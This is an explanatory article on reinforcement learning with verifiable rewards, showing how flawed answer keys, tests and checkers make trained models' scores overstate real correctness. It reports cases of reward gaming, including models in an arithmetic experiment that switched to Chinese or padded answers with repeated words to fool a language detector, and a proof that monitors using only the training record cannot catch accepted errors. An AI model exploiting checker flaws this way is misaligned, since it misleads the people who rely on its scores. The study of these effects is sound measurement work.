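# Does training a model on its scoring criterion inflate its score relative to semantic correctness?

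## Rewards, scoring criteria and correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and is adjusted so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For language models, the reward long came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and gives a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on an open family of language models. By 2026, most open reasoning models relied on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

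Programs that assign rewards during training also score the tests developers use to evaluate a finished model. Sometimes the test uses the same scoring rule as the reward, and sometimes the two rules only partly agree. A model trained on the test's scoring rule will usually score higher on it than a model trained on something else. The share of its answers that are correct may not rise by as much, or at all, because no scoring rule matches correctness exactly.

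### How a reward changes the policy

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. In each training cycle, the policy samples some answers, the rule accepts or rejects each one, and an update to the model's weights makes some of those answers more probable and others less. In *Tulu 3*, an accepted answer earned 10 points and a rejected one earned none. Training also included a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, that increased as the policy drifted from its starting point, which limited how much the model changed in pursuit of reward.

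The update that most work now builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run), taking the group's average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

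advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable and an answer with a negative one less probable.

In an invented example, a task asks for one word meaning "to speak softly", and the key accepts *whisper*, *murmur*, *mumble* and *rustle*. The policy samples four answers, and two are on the key. The mean reward is therefore 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

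| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Correct English answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | yes |
| rustle | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | no |
| breathe | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | yes |
| shout | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | no |

The update doesn't account for how these verbs are used. It pushes *rustle* up exactly as much as *whisper*, even though people don't rustle when they talk. It also pushes *breathe* down exactly as much as *shout*, even though someone can breathe a word into a neighbour's ear.

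The size of the update depends on how rarely answers are accepted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage as √((1−p)/p) for an accepted answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a rejected one, where p is the probability that the policy's answer is accepted. When p is one half, these are +1 and −1, as in the table. If *rustle* had been the only accepted answer of the four, it would have received +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so a mistaken acceptance has the most weight on questions where the policy's answers are rarely accepted. A group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no gradient. Gupta and Joshi describe two common variants: Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO filters out groups with identical rewards. Neither variant changes which answers score above their group's average.

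Mroueh also solves for the result of an ideal update, in which the policy can take any distribution, subject to the KL penalty. An answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model times a factor that depends only on whether the rule accepts it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two accepted answers therefore keep their proportions. If *whisper* was six times as likely as *rustle* before training, it is still six times as likely afterwards, and both are more likely than before. Mroueh proves that repeated updates of this kind settle at a "probability of success" above the reference model's, where success means only that an answer receives a reward of 1.

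Real networks are less orderly because all answers depend on the same weights, so a change that favours one word can also favour others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that wrong answers make up a growing share of accepted answers whenever the step that raises reward also raises the log-probability of accepted errors, as a group, faster than that of correct answers. Reward then rises while the accepted answers get worse on average. If the shift is strong enough, the policy gives fewer correct answers than before.

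### Three sets of answers

Keeping these matters apart takes three sets. The reward key, R, is the set of answers that earn reward in training. The scoring criterion, E, is the set of answers that count as right when someone evaluates the trained policy. The truth, T, is the set of answers that are in fact correct for the task as stated. For "to speak softly":

- T = {whisper, murmur, mumble, breathe}
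- E = {whisper, murmur, mumble, rustle}

The group of four above trained on E, so R and E were the same set. In an experiment that compares several training set-ups, each set-up is called an arm. An arm is criterion-aligned if its reward key is the scoring criterion. An arm that trained on a shorter list, or one from a different thesaurus, would have its own R.

*Rustle* is in E but not in T, so it is a false positive, a wrong answer that the rule accepts. *Breathe* is in T but not in E, so it is a false negative, a correct answer that the rule rejects. Precision and recall measure how well the criterion fits the truth. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, the size of E∩T divided by the size of E. Recall is the share of correct answers that the rule accepts, the size of E∩T divided by the size of T. Both are 3/4 here, and they are equal only because E and T each have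 four members. Removing *rustle* from the key would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two ratios to answer keys written by language models. The definitions also apply to R.

Precision and recall are properties of the rule, but a policy's results also depend on which answers it gives. Its measured score is the probability that its answer lies in E, and its semantic correctness is the probability that its answer lies in T. A policy that always answers *whisper* has 1 on both measures. One that always answers *rustle* has a measured score of 1 and a semantic correctness of 0, and one that always answers *breathe* has a measured score of 0 and a semantic correctness of 1. The key's precision is 3/4 in all three cases. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction for the reward key, where an omission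 or a wrong inclusion affects training only in proportion to how often the policy produces the word.

Much of the literature uses a different pair of numbers, which are easy to confuse with these. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-positive rate as the chance that a wrong answer earns reward, and the false-negative rate as the chance that a correct answer earns none. These rates divide by the number of wrong answers and the number of correct answers, respectively, whereas precision divides by the number of accepted answers. In the sampled group, one of the two wrong answers passed and one of the two correct answers failed, so both rates are 1/2. The paper shows that these errors multiply the reward's average advantage for being correct by 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).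 Here that factor is zero, and in the table the correct and wrong answers both have an average advantage of 0. The rewards in this group therefore gave the model no push towards correct answers, even though three of the key's four entries were good.

Their model assumes that grading errors are random, with the same odds for every wrong answer and the same odds for every correct one, though they acknowledge that real errors often depend on what an answer contains. A fixed key is an extreme case of such dependence. *Rustle* passes every time, so a policy can learn to say it, whereas it could not learn to exploit random errors. Gupta and Joshi organise their survey around this difference between random and systematic errors. They read the evidence as showing that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or wreck it, sometimes even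 when they are rare at first.

Rules in actual use depart from T both by rejecting correct answers and by accepting wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs for checking mathematics answers on responses to problems from four training collections. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder collections, because such programs reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "3 hours" when the key has "180 minutes". Their stand-in for T was GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human judgements on a check of 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the figures are credible but not exact. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and pass wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a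 standard coding benchmark, that lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

A given task also has no single obvious E. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits four widely used implementations of mathematics checkers, collecting 307,420 verdicts on answers rewritten to be mathematically identical to the reference answers. Two configurations of the same software library had acceptance rates 26 points apart and disagreed on 49.9% of answer pairs. Because the rewrites were all equivalent to the reference answers, this gap does not reflect any model's ability. People who pick a configuration are therefore also picking a criterion, usually without realizing it.

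### New questions under the old rule

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on held-out items, which the model did not train on. *Tulu 3* did this with MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its policy trained on the training problems with a reward that used the MATH evaluation's "flex" answer-matching logic, and the final evaluation used flex matching on the test problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.0 to 43.7. Since the test problems were new, memorised answers to the training problems cannot explain the gain. However, *Tulu 3* also describes the verifiable reward as "correctness on the train set", which treats R as though it were T.

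New questions cannot reveal where the answer key differs from the correct answers if their keys come from the same source. For example, the key for "to speak softly" might contain *rustle* because its compilers used a thesaurus that groups soft sounds with soft speech. If the same thesaurus supplies every other key, the one for "to speak in a rough voice" might list *creak*. A policy trained on a few thousand such keys can learn that words for sounds are accepted as words for speech, and this rule will earn points on questions it has never seen. The resulting rise in its held-out score is real generalisation, but of a rule that includes the thesaurus's mistakes. The synonym experiment of Chen and colleagues has this structure, with 360 of its 2,400 items set aside for evaluation and scored with the same dictionary as the training items.

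Moya and colleagues support this point with a proof. They imagine two worlds with the same prompts, starting policy, training algorithm and verifier. Every accepted answer is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training depends on the verifier's output and not on correctness, so the complete record of training (every answer, reward, probability and gradient) has the same distribution in both worlds. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise alarms at the same rate in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false alarm rate. More observations from the same verifier do not help. The proof assumes a verifier with no false negatives. The "speak softly" key does not meet this assumption, but allowing false negatives only adds to the ways of labeling answers correct or incorrect that fit the record. The argument also applies to a held-out test scored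 under the old rule, since those scores also come only from the verifier.

Breaking the tie requires information about T from another source. One source is adjudication, in which a person judges answers under written rules. Anyone who knows English can reject *rustle*, for example. Another is a held-out criterion, a scoring rule that was not used in training and, ideally, has different faults. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tests models on new rules rather than new questions. It introduces IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, with constraints that models had not trained on, and finds that most models overfit a small set of familiar constraints. This result does not by itself show that the old rules were inaccurate, because a new constraint is a new task as well as a new rule. A model may fail it because it lacks a skill, even if the old rules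 scored the old tasks accurately. A held-out criterion therefore gives the cleanest comparison when the task stays the same and only the scoring changes.

In most comparisons of reward keys, two arms start from the same policy and differ only in the key used for the reward. One trains on the scoring criterion, the other trains on a different key, and the criterion scores both. In a synonym experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, the criterion-aligned arm finished 18.5 points ahead, which they call its "criterion-alignment advantage". They conclude that training on a key that disagrees with the criterion lowers performance on that criterion. The experiment does not by itself establish an equally large loss in semantic correctness. That depends on how many of each arm's accepted answers are wrong and how many of its rejected answers are right, which the scores don't measure.

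## Training on the same rule, on a subset of it, or on a rule that only overlaps

An arm that doesn't train on the scoring criterion might use a list of accepted answers that is shorter than the criterion's, longer, or only partly the same. The effect on the score differs a great deal between these cases. On any item, a reward key R can differ from the criterion E through omissions, which are answers that E accepts but R doesn't reward, and extras, which are answers that R rewards but E rejects. Chen and colleagues call the effect of omissions starvation and the effect of extras pollution.

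The criterion for "to speak softly" is still E = {whisper, murmur, mumble, rustle}. Each row below pairs it with a different reward key.

| Relation | Reward key R | Omissions | Extras | Score on E of a policy that earns full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R equals E | whisper, murmur, mumble, rustle | none | none | 100% |
| R is a proper subset of E | whisper, murmur | mumble, rustle | none | 100% |
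| R contains E and more | whisper, murmur, mumble, rustle, shout | none | shout | anything from 0 to 100% |
| R and E overlap | whisper, breathe, shout | murmur, mumble, rustle | breathe, shout | anything from 0 to 100% |

Omissions and extras are errors only relative to E. E includes *rustle* by mistake and marks *breathe* wrong even though it is good English. A key that omits *rustle* or includes *breathe* is therefore better than E on that word, and an arm trained on that key can lose points on E as a result.

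### What full reward guarantees

The result for subsets has a short proof. Write π(A | x) for the probability that the policy's answer to item x lies in the set A, and E∖R for the answers in E that are not in R. Suppose that R is a non-empty subset of E on every item. Every answer in E is then either in R or an omission, so

π(E | x) = π(R | x) + π(E∖R | x) ≥ π(R | x)

The average of the left side over the items is the measured score, and the average of the right side is the average reward, so the score is at least the reward. Because R is never empty, a policy can earn full reward on every item, and any policy that does also gets a full score. A policy that earns 95% of the available reward scores at least 95%.

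Training on a pure subset therefore doesn't lower the score under E at the optimum when the task asks for one answer. A policy that always answers *whisper* is right under both keys, whether or not it learns that E also accepts *mumble*.

The same proof works with T in place of E. The shorter key does better here because both of its answers, *whisper* and *murmur*, are in T, so full reward on it guarantees full semantic correctness. A policy can earn full reward on E by always answering *rustle*, which is not in T.

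For keys with extras, Chen and colleagues give the general relation in an appendix: reward minus score equals the probability of an extra minus the probability of an omission. If R contains all of E, there are no omissions, so the score can never exceed the reward. A policy that always answers *shout* would earn full reward on the longer key but score zero. If the sets only overlap, either number can be larger. If someone describes a key as a subset, but a policy's reward is higher than its score on the same answers, the key must contain extras.

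The guarantee applies only at the end of training, so the score can fall before then. Moya and colleagues use a definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022), under which a proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Even a subset key is hackable by this definition if E is treated as the true standard. A policy that always answers *mumble* has a reward of 0 and a score of 1, while one that alternates between *whisper* and *shout* has a reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward and halves the score, which the proof allows because the score is still no lower than the reward.

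The ideal update that Mroueh derived can't take such a path, because it reduces the probabilities of all unrewarded answers by the same proportion. It still leaves a small gap between the arms, because the KL penalty keeps both from reaching full reward. Suppose a policy starts with 30% of its probability on *whisper*, 10% each on *murmur*, *mumble* and *rustle*, and 40% on words that E rejects. If training makes rewarded answers ten times as likely relative to the others, the arm trained on E scores 93.8% and the arm trained on {whisper, murmur} scores 91.3%. If the factor is 100, the scores are 99.3% and 99.0%.

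### How a subset can still lose points

A larger gap needs another explanation, which may be that one of the proof's conditions doesn't hold. One condition is that every item has a rewarded answer. If the key is empty for a tenth of the items, the reward can't exceed 90%, and the proof doesn't cover the score on that tenth. Every group of answers to those items earns identical rewards and so gives no gradient. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) notes that training on a domain where the checker rejects everything can only plateau. The policy might still improve on such items through what it learns from others.

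A key can also have entries that the policy almost never produces. If half of a policy's answers are in E, only 0.4% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer. If R covers a tenth of the policy's answers, 43% of groups contain no rewarded answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. Cai and colleagues make the more general point that false negatives slow convergence by removing informative gradients.

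Egashira and colleagues tested how much this delay matters in the end. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, which a program can check exactly. With an exact checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. They then made the checker reject correct answers that contained a common piece of formula markup. The models first dropped the markup, then improved at arithmetic, and finished close to the accuracy they had reached with the exact checker. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved, after a longer delay.

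These keys were true subsets, because every rewarded answer was also correct, and the results fit the proof well. The conditions were also favourable, since the models saw new questions at every step and every question had some rewarded way of giving the right answer. Ordinary mathematics training can go less well. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Xu and colleagues in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected some correct answers. Training with that checker ended at 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers repaired the false rejections. A subset key can therefore lower the score by a few points in a realistic training run, even though it doesn't lower the score at the optimum.

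A model can also lose marks on new items, because full reward in training guarantees full marks only on the training items. A key that keeps the most common word for each meaning may teach a habit that works on new items, but one that keeps a single obscure word per meaning may teach little beyond those words. The arm trained on E can also learn the thesaurus's mistakes, which earn points on new items. An arm whose key leaves out *rustle* and similar entries is not rewarded for learning them, so it would score lower on E without being less correct.

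Finally, the key may only overlap with the criterion. Chen and colleagues describe the key in their synonym experiment as "a proper subset" of the criterion, but 25.8% of the answers it rewarded from the untrained policy were outside the criterion, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When the task asks for every answer

The proof assumes that one accepted word is enough. Suppose the task is instead to list every word that means "to speak softly", and a list earns reward only if it matches the key exactly. The shorter key rewards only the list {whisper, murmur}, while the criterion accepts only the list of all four words. The first list is a subset of the second, but no response satisfies both rules, so a policy that earns full reward scores zero on the criterion.

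A more lenient score would give partial credit. The F1 measure, which Chen and colleagues use to compare a model-written key with a reference set, divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the two lists. For {whisper, murmur} against E, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. With F1, omissions lower the score even at the optimum.

Rewarding variety has a similar effect. If an evaluation samples many answers to each item and counts the distinct accepted ones, a policy that gives only words from the shorter key can reach two, whereas E allows four. Training on E doesn't by itself produce all four. The usual binary reward depends only on whether each answer is correct (*F-GRPO*, 2026), so a policy that only ever answers *whisper* earns full reward under either key. Training also can't reward a rare word in groups where it doesn't appear, and a word with a probability of 1% is missing from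 92% of groups of eight. The choice of key matters most if the reward increases with the number of distinct correct answers, because the arm with the shorter key then earns nothing for adding *mumble*.

### Fewer tests accept more programs

The word "subset" can mislead in code. Removing answers from a synonym key makes it stricter, but removing tests from a test suite makes it looser. A program must pass every test to be accepted, so removing one can only add to the accepted programs.

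Take a task that asks for the largest number in a list, with three tests:

- [1, 2, 3] should give 3
- [5, 2] should give 5
- [−4, −1] should give −1

One faulty program starts from zero and keeps any larger number. It passes the tests on positive numbers but returns 0 for [−4, −1]. If the reward leaves out that test, the program earns full reward but fails the full suite. A reward made from only some of the scoring tests therefore belongs in the table's third row, where R contains E and more, and the score can't exceed the reward. The guarantee for subsets applies when the reward suite contains all the scoring tests plus others.

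Even a long test suite normally accepts some wrong programs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that must decide whether a program is correct, and starts from the fact that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is correct. If training checks the verdict "correct" by running tests, it rewards the model for giving that verdict on every buggy program the tests miss.

This reasoning assumes that the tests are correct. A test with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs, and language models often write such tests. Chen and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write 164 test suites, of which 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution because their expected outputs were wrong. Adding such tests makes a suite stricter without bringing it closer to T.

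Suites from different sources may not be nested either. Zhang (2026) trains on two suites for the same 378 Python tasks in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and the suites share no tests on 313 of those tasks. The longer suite may reject many more wrong programs and still accept some that the shorter one would reject.

### Errors in the key and errors the policy meets

The share of a key's entries that are wrong is a poor guide to how often a policy's answers are affected by an error. A set-level error rate counts entries (omissions as a share of E, extras as a share of R), while a policy-weighted rate counts the policy's answers.

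The key {whisper, murmur} omits half of E. Suppose a policy answers *whisper* 60% of the time, *murmur* 20%, and *mumble* and *rustle* 5% each. E accepts 90% of its answers, and only 10 of those 90 points go unrewarded, so the policy-weighted omission rate is 11%. The gap between the two rates was about as large in the synonym experiment, where the key omitted 49% of the criterion's words but only about 12% of the policy's accepted answers went unrewarded, because the policy mostly gave common words that were on the key.

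Under Mroueh's ideal update, training makes omissions less likely, along with all other unrewarded answers, while extras keep their share of the probability on rewarded answers. Suppose a policy trained on {whisper, breathe, shout} starts with 30% on *whisper*, 5% on *breathe* and 15% on *shout*. Only *whisper* is in E, and it has 60% of the rewarded probability, so the score on E approaches 60% as the KL penalty weakens. Counting the three words equally would give 33%.

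Actual training can depart from this pattern. In the synonym experiment, omissions still made up 12% of the policy's accepted answers after training on the key, compared with 11% before. A policy's wrong answers can also shift towards those that the key rewards. Egashira and colleagues ran versions of their arithmetic task in which the checker also accepted wrong sums within a fixed distance of the true one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. Nearly all rewards were then equal, and learning stalled below the level reached with the exact checker. The researchers next allowed errors on only one side of the true sum. This key accepted a smaller set of wrong answers and had a lower false-positive rate at the start, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to the one-sided tolerance pushing the model towards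 overestimates or underestimates.

Measurements taken before training can miss such changes. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed collections of outputs. In one study they cite, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% of those from a stronger model. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-negative rate during training, by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Finding wrongly rewarded answers requires sampling the rewarded answers too, and sampling them again as the policy changes.

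## What it means for a score to be inflated

A policy's measured score can differ from its semantic correctness only through answers that are in one of the sets E and T but not the other. *Whisper* is in both, so it adds to both numbers, and *shout* is in neither, so it adds to neither. If π(A) is the probability that the policy's answer lies in the set A, averaged over the items, then:

score = π(E) = π(E∩T) + π(E∖T)

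correctness = π(T) = π(E∩T) + π(T∖E)

Subtracting correctness from the score cancels the shared term:

π(E) − π(T) = π(E∖T) − π(T∖E)

The score therefore exceeds correctness by the probability of a false positive minus the probability of a false negative. Chen and colleagues gave the same relation for reward and score; here E replaces the reward key and T replaces the criterion. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any policy, however it was trained.

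Cai and colleagues counted both kinds of error for two checkers on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its score was 10.4 points too low. A language model judge rejected 81 correct answers but accepted 168 wrong ones, so its score was 17.4 points too high. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. For example, a policy that answers *rustle* half the time and *breathe* the other half has a score equal to its correctness, although E misjudges every answer.

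### Levels, gains and gaps

Inflation can mean different things for a score, a gain and a lead. A policy's score is inflated if π(E) − π(T) is positive. Its gain over the untrained model is inflated if training increases that difference. One trained arm's lead over another is inflated if π(E) − π(T) is larger in the arm with the higher score.

In the invented example below, one arm trains on E and another trains on the shorter key {whisper, murmur}. All other answers are wrong, and E rejects them.

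| Answer | In E | In T | Before training | Trained on E | Trained on the shorter key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| murmur | yes | yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| mumble | yes | yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| breathe | no | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| rustle | yes | no | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| other | no | no | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Measured score | | | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
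| Semantic correctness | | | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Score minus correctness | | | −0.10 | +0.16 | −0.01 |

Training on E raises the policy's score by 33 points and its correctness by 7, about a fifth as much. The other 26 points are inflation, of which 8 come from the rise in *rustle* and 18 from the fall in *breathe*.

The trained policy's score overstates its correctness by only 16 points. The other 10 points come from before training, when the score understated correctness because the policy often output *breathe*. An audit of only the trained policy would miss those 10 points.

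The arm trained on E finishes 4 points ahead of the other arm on the score but 13 points behind on correctness, so the gap is inflated by 17 points. The other arm's gain is also inflated, by 9 points. Its score rose by 29 points and its correctness by 20, because the shorter key also omits *breathe*, a correct answer that the policy used to give and that earned no reward. The gain of the arm trained on E is inflated by 26 points, and the difference between 26 and 9 is the 17 points in the gap. Comparing two arms removes the inflation they have in common, which is useful for choosing between keys but can hide how much each gain overstates the improvement in correctness.

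Correcting the key and rescoring the same answers shows how much each mistake contributes. The first arm's gain would be 25 points with *rustle* removed, 15 with *breathe* added instead, and 7 with both corrections. In this example, leaving out *breathe* distorts the gain more than including *rustle*. Missing words are also harder to find, because a reviewer has to think of them instead of checking words already on the list. When Chen and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model to review synonym keys, it caught 86% of the wrong entries they had planted but recovered only 15% of the correct words they had deleted.

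Measured gains can mislead for reasons unrelated to E and T. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons that allow the trained model more attempts per question, test questions that leak into training data, and "attempt inflation", in which a trained model answers questions it would once have declined. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A lucky guess or a memorised answer is still in T if it is right, so it raises semantic correctness along with the score. These problems are reasons to doubt that a model has become more capable, even when the criterion judges every answer correctly.

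### Why training on the criterion might inflate its score

The argument for expecting inflation has four premises:

1. The reward key and the criterion make the same errors.
2. The criterion departs from the truth.
3. The policy can reach the answers where it departs.
4. Training on the criterion moves more probability in the direction of those errors than happens in the comparison, whether that is the untrained model or another arm.

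Moving in the direction of the errors means producing more false positives, fewer false negatives or both. By the identity, premise 4 is equivalent to the conclusion that score minus correctness rises more in the criterion-aligned arm. The other three premises are reasons to expect this, but any of the four could be false.

**Shared errors.** A criterion-aligned arm's reward necessarily contains the criterion's errors, while a reward from another source may not. A separately compiled thesaurus might leave out *rustle* and list *breathe*, and training on it would then steer the model away from E's mistakes. But a different key can still share some of E's errors, as the shorter key in the example shares one of the two. Random grading errors are less likely to be shared, because a chance error in training won't necessarily recur on the same answers in the test.

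**Departure from the truth.** This premise fails if E equals T, as it can in arithmetic, where a program can decide every answer. Elsewhere, exact matching may accept hardly any wrong answers and still reject many correct ones. The score then can't exceed correctness, but a gain can still be inflated. If training taught the policy in Cai and colleagues' MATH500 count only to write its answers in the accepted form, the rule-based score would rise by 10.4 points with no change in correctness. Gupta and Joshi note that work on RLVR often treats the checker as exact, and that one such project, PRIME, calls exact matching unhackable.

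In *Where the Verifier Fails*, checkers' acceptance rates for correct answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%, so the checkers can't all equal T. What belongs in T also depends partly on how the task is defined. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The same score can therefore be inflated as a measure of reasoning but accurate as a measure of final answers.

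**Reachable errors.** A false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts, can inflate a policy's score only if the policy produces it. Egashira and colleagues tested checkers that wrongly accepted answers showing a particular behaviour, such as using a certain word. The effect on training depended mainly on how often the behaviour appeared initially and how well it aligned with the true reward. Zhang observes that wrong programs that pass weak tests read as honest attempts, so a false positive needn't be a trick. A false negative, a correct answer that the checker rejects, can contribute to inflation only if the starting policy produces it. A policy that never produced *breathe* has no correct but unrewarded answers of that kind for training to remove.

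Training can inflate the score on held-out items only if the scoring criterion's errors also form a pattern, such as the thesaurus's confusion of sounds with speech. A model can't learn isolated errors in the answer key from other items.

**Movement towards the errors.** The existence of errors doesn't ensure that training shifts probability towards them. Suppose a criterion accepts each wrong answer with probability f and rejects each correct one with probability n, whatever the answer contains. If c is the policy's correctness, then

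score = (1 − n)c + f(1 − c) = f + (1 − f − n)c

If f and n stay fixed, the gain in score is (1 − f − n) times the gain in correctness. Cai and colleagues found that such errors shrink the training signal by the same factor. With both rates at 10%, a 10-point rise in correctness raises the score by 8 points, so a criterion with constant error rates understates improvement. When correctness rises, the score can rise by more only if the error rates change as the policy learns.

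These rates change a lot in the example. *Rustle* rises from a third of the wrong answers to 78%, and *breathe* falls from 29% of the correct answers to 3%. If the rates had not changed, a 7-point rise in correctness would have added less than 3 points to the score.

Under Mroueh's ideal update, such a change is unavoidable on the training items relative to the untrained model, because false positives gain probability along with all other accepted answers, while false negatives lose probability. If an ideal update had brought the policy in the table to the same score of 0.93, its correctness would have reached 0.81, and 22 of the 33 points would still have been inflation.

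That guarantee doesn't extend to real networks or to comparisons between arms. If correct answers follow a consistent pattern and the key's mistakes don't, a network's shared weights may favour the correct answers, so that *rustle* becomes rarer even though it gets full reward. In a comparison, the other arm may have been trained on a worse key. An arm trained to answer *rustle* every time would have a more inflated score than one trained on E, so the comparison would understate the benefit of training on E.

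### The case for training on the evaluation metric

According to an older view, the model trained on its scoring criterion is simply the one trained properly. If researchers will judge a system by one measure, training it on another is a defect that predictably lowers its score.

Machine translation researchers adopted this view in the early 2000s. Their systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted combination of a few features, and developers had to choose the weights. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed choosing the weights that gave the best results on the evaluation metric. The metric depends only on which translation ranks first, so it has no gradient to follow. The method instead searches along a line through the space of weights and checks the metric at each point where a different translation becomes the top-ranked one.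 Och expected that with this training, "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Neubig and Watanabe, in a survey of 12 years of research, describe optimising a system's parameters for translation accuracy as a fundamental part of virtually all modern statistical systems.

The problem returned when developers trained neural networks to predict the next word of a reference text but evaluated whole outputs with metrics such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified two mismatches. The first, which the paper calls exposure bias, is that the model continued correct text during training but had to continue its own output, including its mistakes, in use. The second is that the training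 loss applied to single words, while the metric applied to the whole text.

Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary next-word training and gradually switches to reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. They chose BLEU and ROUGE-2, a similar metric for summaries, as rewards because they used these metrics at test time. MIXER beat their baselines on summarisation, translation and image captioning when all the models generated text greedily, choosing the most likely word at each step.

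Only one of these mismatches is a reason to train on the criterion. Any reward applied to the model's own outputs removes exposure bias, even if the reward comes from a different key. Both arms of a modern RLVR comparison already train on the model's own outputs, so exposure bias can't explain a gap between them. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute BLEU during training, nevertheless offers directly optimising a metric like BLEU as a solution to exposure bias.

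Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, gives a more careful recent defence of using evaluation metrics as rewards. Both should stand in for human judgement, so Gehrmann considers metrics well suited to the job. In one test of identifying the translation that people had rated higher, CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, was correct for 86% of hard English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on Chinese-to-English pairs (59% against 77%). Gehrmann wants researchers in the two areas to share methods, but rejects using the same metric for both training and evaluation, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). For example, early systems trained on word-overlap metrics learned to produce high-scoring text that wasn't fluent.

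Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested Och's expectation in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They tuned the same translation system to many metrics, scored each version on all of them, and asked people to compare some of the translations. Systems usually did best on the family of metrics they had trained on, as the mismatch view predicts. But training on the exact metric used for scoring did not always give the best score. In Chinese-to-English translation, a system trained on a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to three words scored about 0.7 points higher on standard BLEU, which counts up to four, than a system trained on standard BLEU.

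The human judgements are harder to reconcile with Och's expectation. TERp, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference, had agreed better with human judgement than BLEU in earlier studies. On TERp, the Chinese-to-English system trained on TERp beat the one trained on BLEU by about 5 points. But people preferred the BLEU-trained system's translations in 57.5% of comparisons across 200 sentences, the reverse of TERp's ranking. For Arabic, people showed no real preference between the TERp-trained and BLEU-trained systems. Translation quality is a matter of degree, so the identity for sets of right and wrong answers applies here only by analogy. Cer and colleagues conclude that training a system on a metric that agrees with human judgement doesn't guarantee better translations.

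If E equals T, the score equals correctness for every policy, because both error terms in the identity are zero. Chen and colleagues ran one comparison on a numeric task with an exact set of accepted answers, and the criterion-aligned arm finished 1.9 points ahead. That entire lead is in correctness, and the other arm's key was defective in exactly the sense the mismatch view claims.

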